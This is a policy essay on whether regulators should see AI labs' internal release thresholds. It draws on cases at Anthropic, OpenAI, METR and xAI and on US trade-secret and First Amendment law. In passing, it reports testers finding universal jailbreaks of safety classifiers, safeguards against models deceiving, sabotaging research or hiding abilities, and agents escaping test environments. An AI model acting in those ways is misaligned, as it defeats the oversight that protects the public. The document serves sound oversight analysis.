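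Under the FRONTIER Act, what the government could learn about the lab's threshold would depend on whether the lab was "large" or "very large". If it were "large" but not "very large", the Under Secretary would receive its unredacted framework, which would contain the interval only if the lab had included it or a regulation had required it. If it were very large, an IVO would also have access to the internal rule, the 60 tasks and the staff who scored them. The Under Secretary could request that material, or order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings. The government would also have the IVO's own measurement rule, because an applicant for an IVO licence must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. An IVO might run its own 600 tasks and report that the lab's 60 had been too few, whatever interval the lab preferred. It would apply the bill's standard,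 which is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would treat the lab's 20% limit as only one piece of evidence.

If the lab had signed the EU's Code, it would have to tell the AI Office about its 20% threshold, explain why risks below it are acceptable, and give details of its safety margin. An official who read that the lab had compared 10% with 20% could ask what allowance it had made for having only 60 tasks. An answer such as "the gap between 10% and 20% is the margin" would be weak, but the official could at least challenge it. The Code also calls for the Model Report to describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. To do this honestly, the lab would have to state whether that happens at the sixth success or the twelfth.

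## Why a regulator might need the threshold itself

As the invented lab showed, a limit and a test result are not enough to tell whether a developer has kept to its own rule. The case for compulsory disclosure starts from that difficulty:

1. A developer knows much more than a regulator about its models and about how it judged them safe.
2. A regulator can check a promise to meet a standard only against the exact standard.
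3. The standard a developer publishes can differ from the one its staff apply.
4. So a regulator that wants to check the promise needs the internal standard.

People dispute every step of this argument. Someone who accepts the first three steps could still reject the conclusion, because an outside auditor might do the checking instead, or because regulators perhaps shouldn't be checking internal standards.

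### What developers know that regulators don't

Charnock and colleagues argue that AI companies know more than policymakers about the models they use internally, and that this information asymmetry prevents policymakers from assessing the risks. Those models can be well ahead of any that outsiders can try. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company has no plans to release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. Adding the latest internal models raised an estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9.

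Governments can narrow this gap by testing models themselves, and have had some success. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to non-public versions of the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The testers did not need the companies' release criteria to find several ways round these classifiers, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their defences.

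Testing can show how a model and its safeguards behave, but not what the company had decided was good enough. If a government tester finds a trick that gets past a classifier one time in twenty, the company should presumably fix it. But the tester can't tell whether the release breached the company's own standard without knowing whether the company had decided to tolerate one failure in twenty or one in a thousand.

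### Whether checking requires the exact standard

The word "only" in the second step is too strong. Courts routinely enforce vague standards. They can decide whether a driver took reasonable care without knowing the driver's private rule about braking distances, and an official could often judge a developer in the same way. If the invented lab's model had succeeded on 30 of the 60 tasks, it would have failed the "fewer than 20%" standard under every calculation the lab might have chosen, and with 2 successes it would always have passed. The choice of calculation affects the verdict only for results from 6 to 11 successes.

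A company has the most to gain from a favourable calculation when its result falls in that range, and a series of models whose scores rise gradually will tend to pass through it. The 20% figure is also unusually precise. When the published standard is "meaningful counterfactual assistance", competent people could read a much wider range of results either way, and that range might include most of the results a developer is likely to get.

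"Reasonable care" also works as a legal standard because courts have seen many thousands of car accidents and know how ordinary drivers behave. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, whose practices change every few months, and almost no decided cases. With so little basis for comparison, a court or agency would probably accept most explanations a company offered. A regulator can therefore judge clear cases without knowing the developer's exact threshold, but can hardly judge marginal ones without it.

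### Do published frameworks suffice?

Many people would say that a regulator already has what it needs, because SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework. That makes the published text the legal standard, whatever the company's staff have written elsewhere. If the text is vague, the legislature can ask for a clearer one.

Developers also publish some of their measurement rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for a coding model released in February, reports how many attempts the model had at each hacking exercise. It gives the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold on one biology test. It also explains that OpenAI counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so that refusals don't make the model appear less capable than it is.

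The release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to the first public dispute over compliance with SB 53. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company's framework called for special safeguards at that level, to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

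OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, lacked that autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that after reading the documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny any investigation.

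One added clause would have settled what the rule required, and the Midas Project complained partly that OpenAI should have added it before the release. An internal document might also have helped. If staff had written months earlier that both conditions had to hold, that would support OpenAI's account. If they had written the opposite, the company would have had to explain the discrepancy. But a private interpretation can't change what a published promise means to the people who relied on it, so the internal document would mainly help determine whether SB 53's exemption for good-faith statements applied.

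Better drafting would not have settled whether the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure. It relied on tests that it believed could serve as proxies, and on the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. To decide who was right, an official would need to know which proxies OpenAI used, what score would have counted as autonomy, and whether OpenAI had set that score before seeing the result.

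The margin may also have been very thin in another case from the system card. OpenAI explained that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not reached High because it lacked operational consistency, the ability to carry out attacks reliably enough. OpenAI pairs that skill with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, on which the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102. The Safety Advisory Group considered other evidence too, and the deciding difference may have been in another test. If it was in this one, the scoring rule mattered as much as it did for the invented lab.

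### Anthropic and the factor of two

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July version, under which Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects its models' capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and automation is a plausible cause. Crossing the threshold triggers precautions but does not by itself stop Anthropic from releasing models. It is still the best-documented case of a public account differing from a private one, because an outside organisation read both.

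Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. In the public version, it said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

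METR had access to the private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

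The public sentence matched the central estimate, and Anthropic had a reason to think the true figure was even lower. But someone reading it in August would have concluded that the threshold had not been met, while the company privately considered the question open. A regulator with only the public version would have had no reason to ask about it, but one with the private version could have asked in August what Anthropic planned to do if the threshold turned out to have been met.

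Even the private version would not have been enough without the measurement rule. METR's later work shows how much the rule matters. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, in METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on a composite of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. "Twice as fast" is about as ambiguous as "fewer than 20%", because the central estimate is below 2 but the upper end of the interval is well above it.

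METR compared recent progress with a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, METR's baseline would make the acceleration look larger than the policy's would.

Anthropic then changed its public position within days. In the first week of November, it stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because an expectation is enough to meet the threshold. A regulator would therefore want to know the decision rule as well as the measurement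 rule, including whose forecast counts and how confident that person has to be.

This episode gives some support to the view that published documents suffice. On 6 November, four days before the amended filing, Cotra concluded from the policy and METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had taken no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report. However, the findings existed only because Anthropic had given METR access, and the August report on its own suggested that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

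There is also little sign that Anthropic was trying to hide bad news in general. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. One example was an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the use of classifiers meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The sentence about exceeding two is probably missing because people tend to simplify uncertain evidence when they summarise it for the public, and a regulator should expect that even from honest companies.

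California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. His complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The allegation concerns incidents, not thresholds, and the two counts may use different definitions of an incident. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including publishing detailed technical and independent reports. If the allegation is right, though, officials learned about most of the incidents only because they could compel answers.

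### Outside auditors

METR, which is not a regulator, found the difference between Anthropic's two accounts, so perhaps the government should leave the review to specialists and rely on their conclusions. Anthropic makes roughly this case in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the material would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

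Good evaluators do find flaws in developers' risk reports. When METR (2026) reviewed the research-automation section of Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. It noticed, for instance, that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that few agencies have people who would catch.

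METR's largest exercise at Anthropic shows what an auditor can do with unusually good access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is separate from its review of the risk report, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

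The terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Its findings did depend on that material, which included a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up rival developers.

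| Evidence | What METR had | What readers got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Composite benchmark scores | Internal data, including unreleased models | The estimated speed-up and its range |
| Key intermediate measures of progress | Access | Redacted |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Access | Redacted |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | Access | Redacted |
| The unreleased models themselves | No access, and METR did not ask for it | Nothing |
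| Split of computing power between capabilities and safety | Anthropic dropped the planned check | No finding |

Readers therefore could not check the central conclusion or the 80% figure. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. He may be right. Other METR projects had few such problems. Under the terms described in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it redacted nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google,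 Meta and OpenAI, noted that redacted information was important to its conclusions only in explicitly marked places. The November assessment differed, probably because it dealt with the methods that make a lab faster.

METR could see the material that was redacted from its published report. A regulator relying on that report would see only what the public sees, while a confidential filing would give it the evidence METR had. This weakens the argument that auditors make a regulator's access unnecessary. Mowshowitz thinks the redactions were acceptable in exchange for getting the report at all, but suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

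An auditor invited by the company also depends on the company. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and it dropped the check on computing power before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. To its credit, METR criticised them anyway, but oversight shouldn't depend on an auditor's willingness to take that risk.

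A law can fix much of this by giving auditors a right of access and sending their full findings to officials, as the FRONTIER Act would do with its independent verification organizations. The regulator would then have expert help with the reading, but it would still need the threshold to know what the auditor had checked. An auditor who reports that a developer complied with its own criteria tells the government very little if those criteria were lax, and only someone who has read them can know whether they were. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public high-level summaries and sharing sensitive details with "trusted third parties and regulators". The auditor contributes expertise, while the regulator can order a company to act.

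### Whether regulators could use what they receive

METR's assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, for one threshold at one company. At that rate, an agency reviewing four thresholds at each of five developers would need roughly 550 person-weeks, or about twelve full-time specialists for a year. A national government could afford that. But the specialists are scarce, AI companies pay them very well, and it isn't clear that the agencies that would receive the filings are ready.

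In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would give the work to a new Under Secretary, whose office it creates in a single line of its definitions. An earlier draft of the legislation authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and let the agency pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The FRONTIER Act contains neither provision and gives the office only limited power to charge fees. It also doesn't mention CAISI, the part of the Commerce Department that already tests frontier models. The bill is at an early stage and Congress could still add the money, but an office set up under the present text would struggle to interpret what developers disclosed.

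California's Attorney General's office has shown that it can investigate a frontier developer quickly. It served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. But that investigation concerned a notorious incident and began after the harm. Reading thresholds as they arrive, without an incident to show which page matters, requires technical staff and a different routine.

The European Union is probably further ahead. In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff, although their work also includes research funding and industrial policy, and one of the office's six units handles AI safety. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. The Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old, so nobody can yet judge how well it uses the documents it can demand.

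Sceptics conclude that officials would not read what companies were compelled to file. That could be worse than no filing at all, because after an accident a company could tell a court that the government had held its criteria for a year and never objected. The danger is real for long documents such as Anthropic's August report, which ran to 186 pages by Mowshowitz's count. But the threshold itself can be short. The invented lab's fitted on one page, and an official with some statistical training could read it in a few minutes and question the choice of calculation. A weak agency might do better to demand the threshold and each model's result, and ask for the supporting material only when the result is close to the threshold.

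A more radical objection is that regulators should judge whether a company's models cause harm and leave its internal criteria alone, because the company is best placed to work out how to prevent harm. An official who second-guesses confidence intervals may end up sharing responsibility for decisions that should be the company's alone. Outcome-based enforcement also needs fewer staff, since the agency acts only when something has gone wrong. In the California lawsuit, for example, Bonta is asking a court to judge OpenAI's behavior under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, and he doesn't have to prove that a model missed an internal threshold.

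This approach works well for ordinary harms but badly for catastrophes, partly because compensation can't undo them and partly because they are too rare to learn from. Suppose one developer's threshold allows a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and another's allows 0.1%. After ten years, the first has about a 90% chance of a clean record and the second about 99%. A regulator looking only at outcomes would most likely see two clean records, although one company is running ten times the risk of the other. The thresholds would show the difference immediately, if the companies had written them down honestly and measured what they claimed to measure.

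Regulators can use near misses to judge outcomes without waiting for a disaster. Near misses are much more frequent than disasters, and a regulator can learn from them without knowing any company's release criteria, so an agency with few staff might reasonably start there. But near misses mostly reveal failures that have already begun to happen, such as agents escaping from test environments. They reveal little about a model that could help a novice build a weapon if no novice has tried yet. For risks of that kind, the evidence before release consists almost entirely of the developer's tests and the standard it holds them to. A regulator that prefers not to see that standard would have to set its own and run its own tests, which would take more specialists than reading the developer's.

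## Whether a threshold is a trade secret, and what follows if it is

A developer's main legal objection to disclosing its threshold to anyone is that the threshold is its property. US courts treat many trade secrets as property, and the Constitution limits what a government may do with property. The objection succeeds only if the threshold meets the legal definition of a trade secret, which is harder than it sounds, and the disclosure law treats the threshold in a way the Constitution forbids.

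### The definitions, applied to the invented lab

Section 1839 of title 18 of the US Code defines trade secrets to include "all forms and types" of business, scientific and technical information, including methods, procedures and compilations, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

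Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if people in the field do not generally know it or have ready access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A collection of known facts can qualify if the way they are combined is secret. The two definitions lead to the same result for most business information.

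The invented lab's page contains a 20% limit, 60 test tasks, an exact 95% interval and the name of the executive who may overrule the result. Suppose the lab keeps the page on a restricted server and everyone with access has signed a confidentiality agreement. Those are reasonable measures to protect all four parts. If the lab's public framework mentions the 20% limit, that limit is no longer secret, but the rest of the page still can be. The parts differ mainly in whether keeping them secret has any value.

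The tasks qualify most easily as trade secrets. If each one took a specialist 20 hours to write and check, at $150 an hour, the set cost $180,000, and a rival that obtained it would save most of that. Nobody can work out the tasks by examining the finished model. The lab may also not be free to disclose them. Martinez (2025) points out that developers often license proprietary material from third parties when they build and evaluate models, under agreements that forbid sharing it. If a contractor wrote the tasks, they may be the contractor's trade secret.

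The case for treating the interval as a trade secret is much weaker. The method was published in 1934, so the lab's only secret is that it chose this one, and knowing that wouldn't help a rival build or sell anything better. The case would be stronger for a new method. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, imagines a developer with a novel and highly efficient testing procedure that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise. If the lab had found a way to pick 60 tasks that predicted the result on 6,000, its measurement rule would be the most valuable thing on the page.

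It is also doubtful that the 20% limit is a trade secret. A rival might use it to guess how soon the lab could release its next model, but would more likely compare it with other labs' limits. If the lab's limit were laxer than everyone else's, the lab might lose customers. That loss would come from what the figure revealed about the lab, whereas the definition requires that someone else could profit from using the information. Outsiders may also be able to work out the limit. If the lab published its scores, released models that succeeded on 4, 7 and 9 of the 60 tasks, and held back one that succeeded on 12, anyone could infer a cut-off between 15% and 20%.

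The executive's power to overrule the result has the weakest claim to trade secret protection. OpenAI publishes that its leadership has an equivalent power, and it's hard to see how a competitor could use the executive's name.

The lab could try to claim the whole page as a compilation, which both definitions allow. That works better against a law that requires the whole page than against one that requires specific items. Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, observes in a later article that companies find it easier to claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" details than for general information, because details let a competitor copy the product. This mostly helps regulators, because the limit, the interval and the sign-off procedure are the parts least likely to be trade secrets, and a regulator needs only those to check a release decision against the lab's own rule. It needs the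 tasks only if it also wants to judge whether they were realistic.

### Why a regulator can still ask for it

If a court accepted that all four parts were trade secrets, the lab could sue people who acquire or use them improperly, such as a rival that bribes an employee, but it would have no general right to withhold them from the government. The US trade-secrets statute exempts otherwise lawful activity by federal, state and local government bodies. The EU directive leaves in place rules requiring companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities, or to the public, for reasons of public interest.

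A developer can also keep its trade secret after filing it with a regulator, because protection is lost only by telling people who have no duty to keep the information confidential, and officials can be bound by that duty. For federal employees, the duty comes partly from the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The redaction right in California's SB 53 doesn't cover such filings because, as Martinez notes, it applies only to published documents.

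The serious constitutional disputes are therefore about what happens after the regulator has the secret, and about laws that require developers to publish the secret rather than submit it to a regulator.

### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held for the first time that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling them. Registration required health, safety and environmental data, which had cost the company more than $23.6 million to produce. Monsanto objected that the EPA could disclose the data to the public and use them to assess a rival's application.

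The Court asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the data would stay secret. The answer depended on what confidentiality the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each batch.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about health and safety data | No |
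| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose data that the company had marked, and the agency accepted, as trade secrets | Yes, unless the company received adequate compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | The EPA could disclose most health, safety and environmental data | No |

For the earliest data, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act. The Court replied that a criminal penalty for unauthorised disclosure is not a promise of confidentiality. It added that pesticides had long worried the public, so the company should have foreseen that the government might one day favour disclosure. Justice O'Connor disagreed about this period in a partial dissent reproduced by the O'Connor Institute, objecting that the majority had declined to decide what companies then knew about the regulators' practice.

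Monsanto had notice of the 1978 law's conditions when it submitted its latest data. The company argued that the government was making it give up property in exchange for permission to sell. The Court answered that there is no taking when a company knows the conditions and submits its data to get the economic advantages of registration, as long as the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

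Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the EPA from applying the disputed provisions. A lower court had forbidden the EPA to apply them, but the Supreme Court lifted that order because Monsanto could sue the government for compensation afterwards. Hattingh's 2025 article overstates the result when it describes the Court as having struck down part of the law. The lower court had also thought that the EPA's decision to register a product gave the public all the assurance it needed. The Supreme Court said it was for Congress to decide how much disclosure the public needs.

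If a state now ordered developers to publish their thresholds, those written after the law took effect would be in roughly the position of Monsanto's post-1978 data. The state would find it harder to require publication of thresholds already redacted under SB 53, because a developer could compare its right to redact with the promise Congress made in 1972, though SB 53 does not promise that the right will last. A legislature could avoid the problem by exempting older thresholds, and it would lose little because developers revise their tests so often.

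#### The tobacco case

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in descending order of quantity. The state could then publish the list if it had a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that publication "could reduce risks to public health". The companies had tried and failed to copy one another's formulas by chemical analysis, and they argued that an ordered list of ingredients would make copying much easier. Massachusetts didn't dispute this. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the law in *Philip Morris Incorporated v. F Reilly* (2002), with the three judges split three ways (Holland & Knight, 2004).

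Judge Torruella weighed the companies' expectations, the economic impact and the character of the government's action. The last decided the case for him. Publication would destroy secrets behind brands worth billions of dollars, and the state had to show only that publication "could" help. He doubted that it would help much, since readers might miss a dangerous additive in the middle of a long list. He also pointed to milder laws in Texas and Minnesota. Texas collected the same brand-by-brand lists but kept trade secrets confidential, and Minnesota published only whether a product contained certain named substances, such as arsenic or lead. The companies complied with both laws and had never challenged the Texas one.

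Judge Selya reached the same result with a simpler argument. He thought that if the owner of a trade secret reasonably expects it to stay secret, the government's disclosure of it is a taking that requires compensation, however good the government's reasons. Judge Torruella objected that this would cast doubt on many existing statutes, including the federal chemicals law, which lets the EPA disclose secrets when health or the environment requires it. Judge Lipez, dissenting, thought Massachusetts had clearly promised the companies confidentiality until its conditions for publication were met.

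The decision is weaker support for AI developers than it first appears. Courts normally don't block a taking when the owner can sue for compensation, as *Monsanto* shows. The injunction survived here partly because Massachusetts hadn't raised the point. Torruella also said he might have reconsidered if the law had been tailored to protect health and had been the best way to do so.

His comparison of the states applies quite well to the invented lab. A law that made the lab publish its 20% limit and its interval would resemble Minnesota's, because it would reveal a few facts chosen for their relevance to safety. If the law also required the lab to publish the 60 tasks, it would be closer to the one that failed. A confidential filing of the whole page would match the Texas arrangement, which nobody challenged in court.

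Another part of the opinion gives developers a better argument. Monsanto had received a registration and a period of exclusive use in return for its data. Torruella thought that merely letting a company sell a legal product was not a comparable benefit. No US law yet requires a licence to release a model, so a developer could argue that it too was getting nothing in return for disclosure.

A state could answer with *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court refused to extend *Monsanto* to a scheme that made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished the cases by hazard: "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A model whose own developer rates its cyber abilities as Critical is also hazardous, so its case is closer to *Monsanto*.

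#### xAI's claim

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought the takings argument to AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics such as the sources of the data and the dates of collection. Unlike SB 53, it has no exception for trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime."

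On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He objected mainly that xAI's trade-secret claim was not specific. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) explains that training data could in principle be a trade secret, but xAI had not shown how its own differed from its rivals'.

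xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard argument on 18 November. It had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and the law remains in force. xAI told the appeals court that competitors could learn which data to gather for themselves from an incomplete list of its sources. California replied that the company still hadn't identified a specific secret that it would have to publish.

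That reply has some force, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that a company could, for example, disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule of thumb that makes its filtering better. To Hattingh's knowledge, nobody has ever won the more aggressive of xAI's two takings claims, that the law appropriates a trade secret outright. Hattingh expects SB 53 and the RAISE Act to be safer from challenge than AB 2013, because they deal with catastrophic harm and exempt trade secrets.

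Hattingh also concedes to xAI that disclosing this information to regulators alone could meet some of the public interest in it. This matters for thresholds because, if a court agrees, the option of filing confidentially becomes an argument against compulsory publication, as the Texas law did in the tobacco case.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. A company can object to disclosure on this ground even if the information has no commercial value, so the objection could cover parts of a threshold that are not trade secrets.

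*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the precedent developers are most likely to cite. Another California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report twice a year to the Attorney General on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with posts of each kind. The Attorney General would publish the reports. X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued, and the Ninth Circuit held that these provisions were probably unconstitutional. The court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, because the reports made companies publicly give opinions on contested political questions, such as what counts as hate speech, and did not advertise or sell anything. It thought California could have informed consumers less intrusively, for example by requiring companies to say whether they moderated a category without having to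 define it.

Judge Bernal reached the opposite result on AB 2013. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model. He wrote that nothing was political about a consumer wanting to know whether a developer had trained a model on certain medical data. He then applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning under that test but had not shown that it was likely to.

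The outcome of the appeal may well depend on which test the court applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out the case for a relaxed standard whenever a law requires accurate information about a commercial product, and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes another supporting brief, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer at the hearing where the state's power to demand information would end.

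A published threshold would fall between the two cases. "We release a model if it succeeds on fewer than 20% of these tasks" is a fact about how the lab behaves, and customers might want to know it, while "The remaining risk is acceptable" is an opinion. Courts may not always follow this distinction, because a company's working definition of hate speech is also a fact about how it behaves, and the Ninth Circuit still protected it. But whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is much less politically controversial than whether a post is racist. A disclosure law would be at greater risk if it covered thresholds for harmful manipulation, because the developer has to decide what counts as improper persuasion.

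#### Does a confidential filing avoid the problem?

Disclosing a threshold to a regulator that promises to keep it confidential mostly avoids a takings problem. The owner keeps the secret and rivals learn nothing, so the government has nothing to compensate for unless it breaks its promise.

Requiring a confidential filing is harder to defend under the First Amendment. Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because buyers would use them, but buyers never see a confidential filing. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to give the assessments to the Attorney General on request. The law exempted the assessments from public release, but the court still held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it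 forced businesses to give their opinions about harmful content and to plan how to limit children's access to it.

*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) is another warning. The Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to file the names of their major donors with the Attorney General in confidence, because it burdened freedom of association. The state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the forms online and had hardly ever used them to start an investigation. It could have subpoenaed the information when it needed it.

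Neither case concerned technical safety criteria, and governments have collected confidential tax returns, drug applications and bank records for generations without courts treating these requirements as compelled speech. A duty to file existing thresholds would probably survive a compelled-speech challenge. Both cases suggest, however, that it is safer to require the document the lab uses to make its decisions than to demand a new essay on its product's risks. A regulator that collected every threshold, read none of them and leaked a few would also make another lawsuit more likely.

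### Requests for the regulator's copy

Once a federal agency holds a threshold, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Until 2019, when a company had been required to submit information, many courts let the agency withhold it only if release would hinder the government in collecting such information or cause the company substantial competitive harm.

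The Supreme Court abandoned the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual shops received through the food-stamp programme. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*, the Court held that information is confidential "at least" where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The vote was 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

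*Argus Leader* protects much more of the lab's page than trade-secret law does. The 20% limit may have no competitive value, but the exemption covers it if the lab has always kept it private and the agency has promised to do the same. This also helps the regulator, since developers have less reason to fight a filing that will stay confidential.

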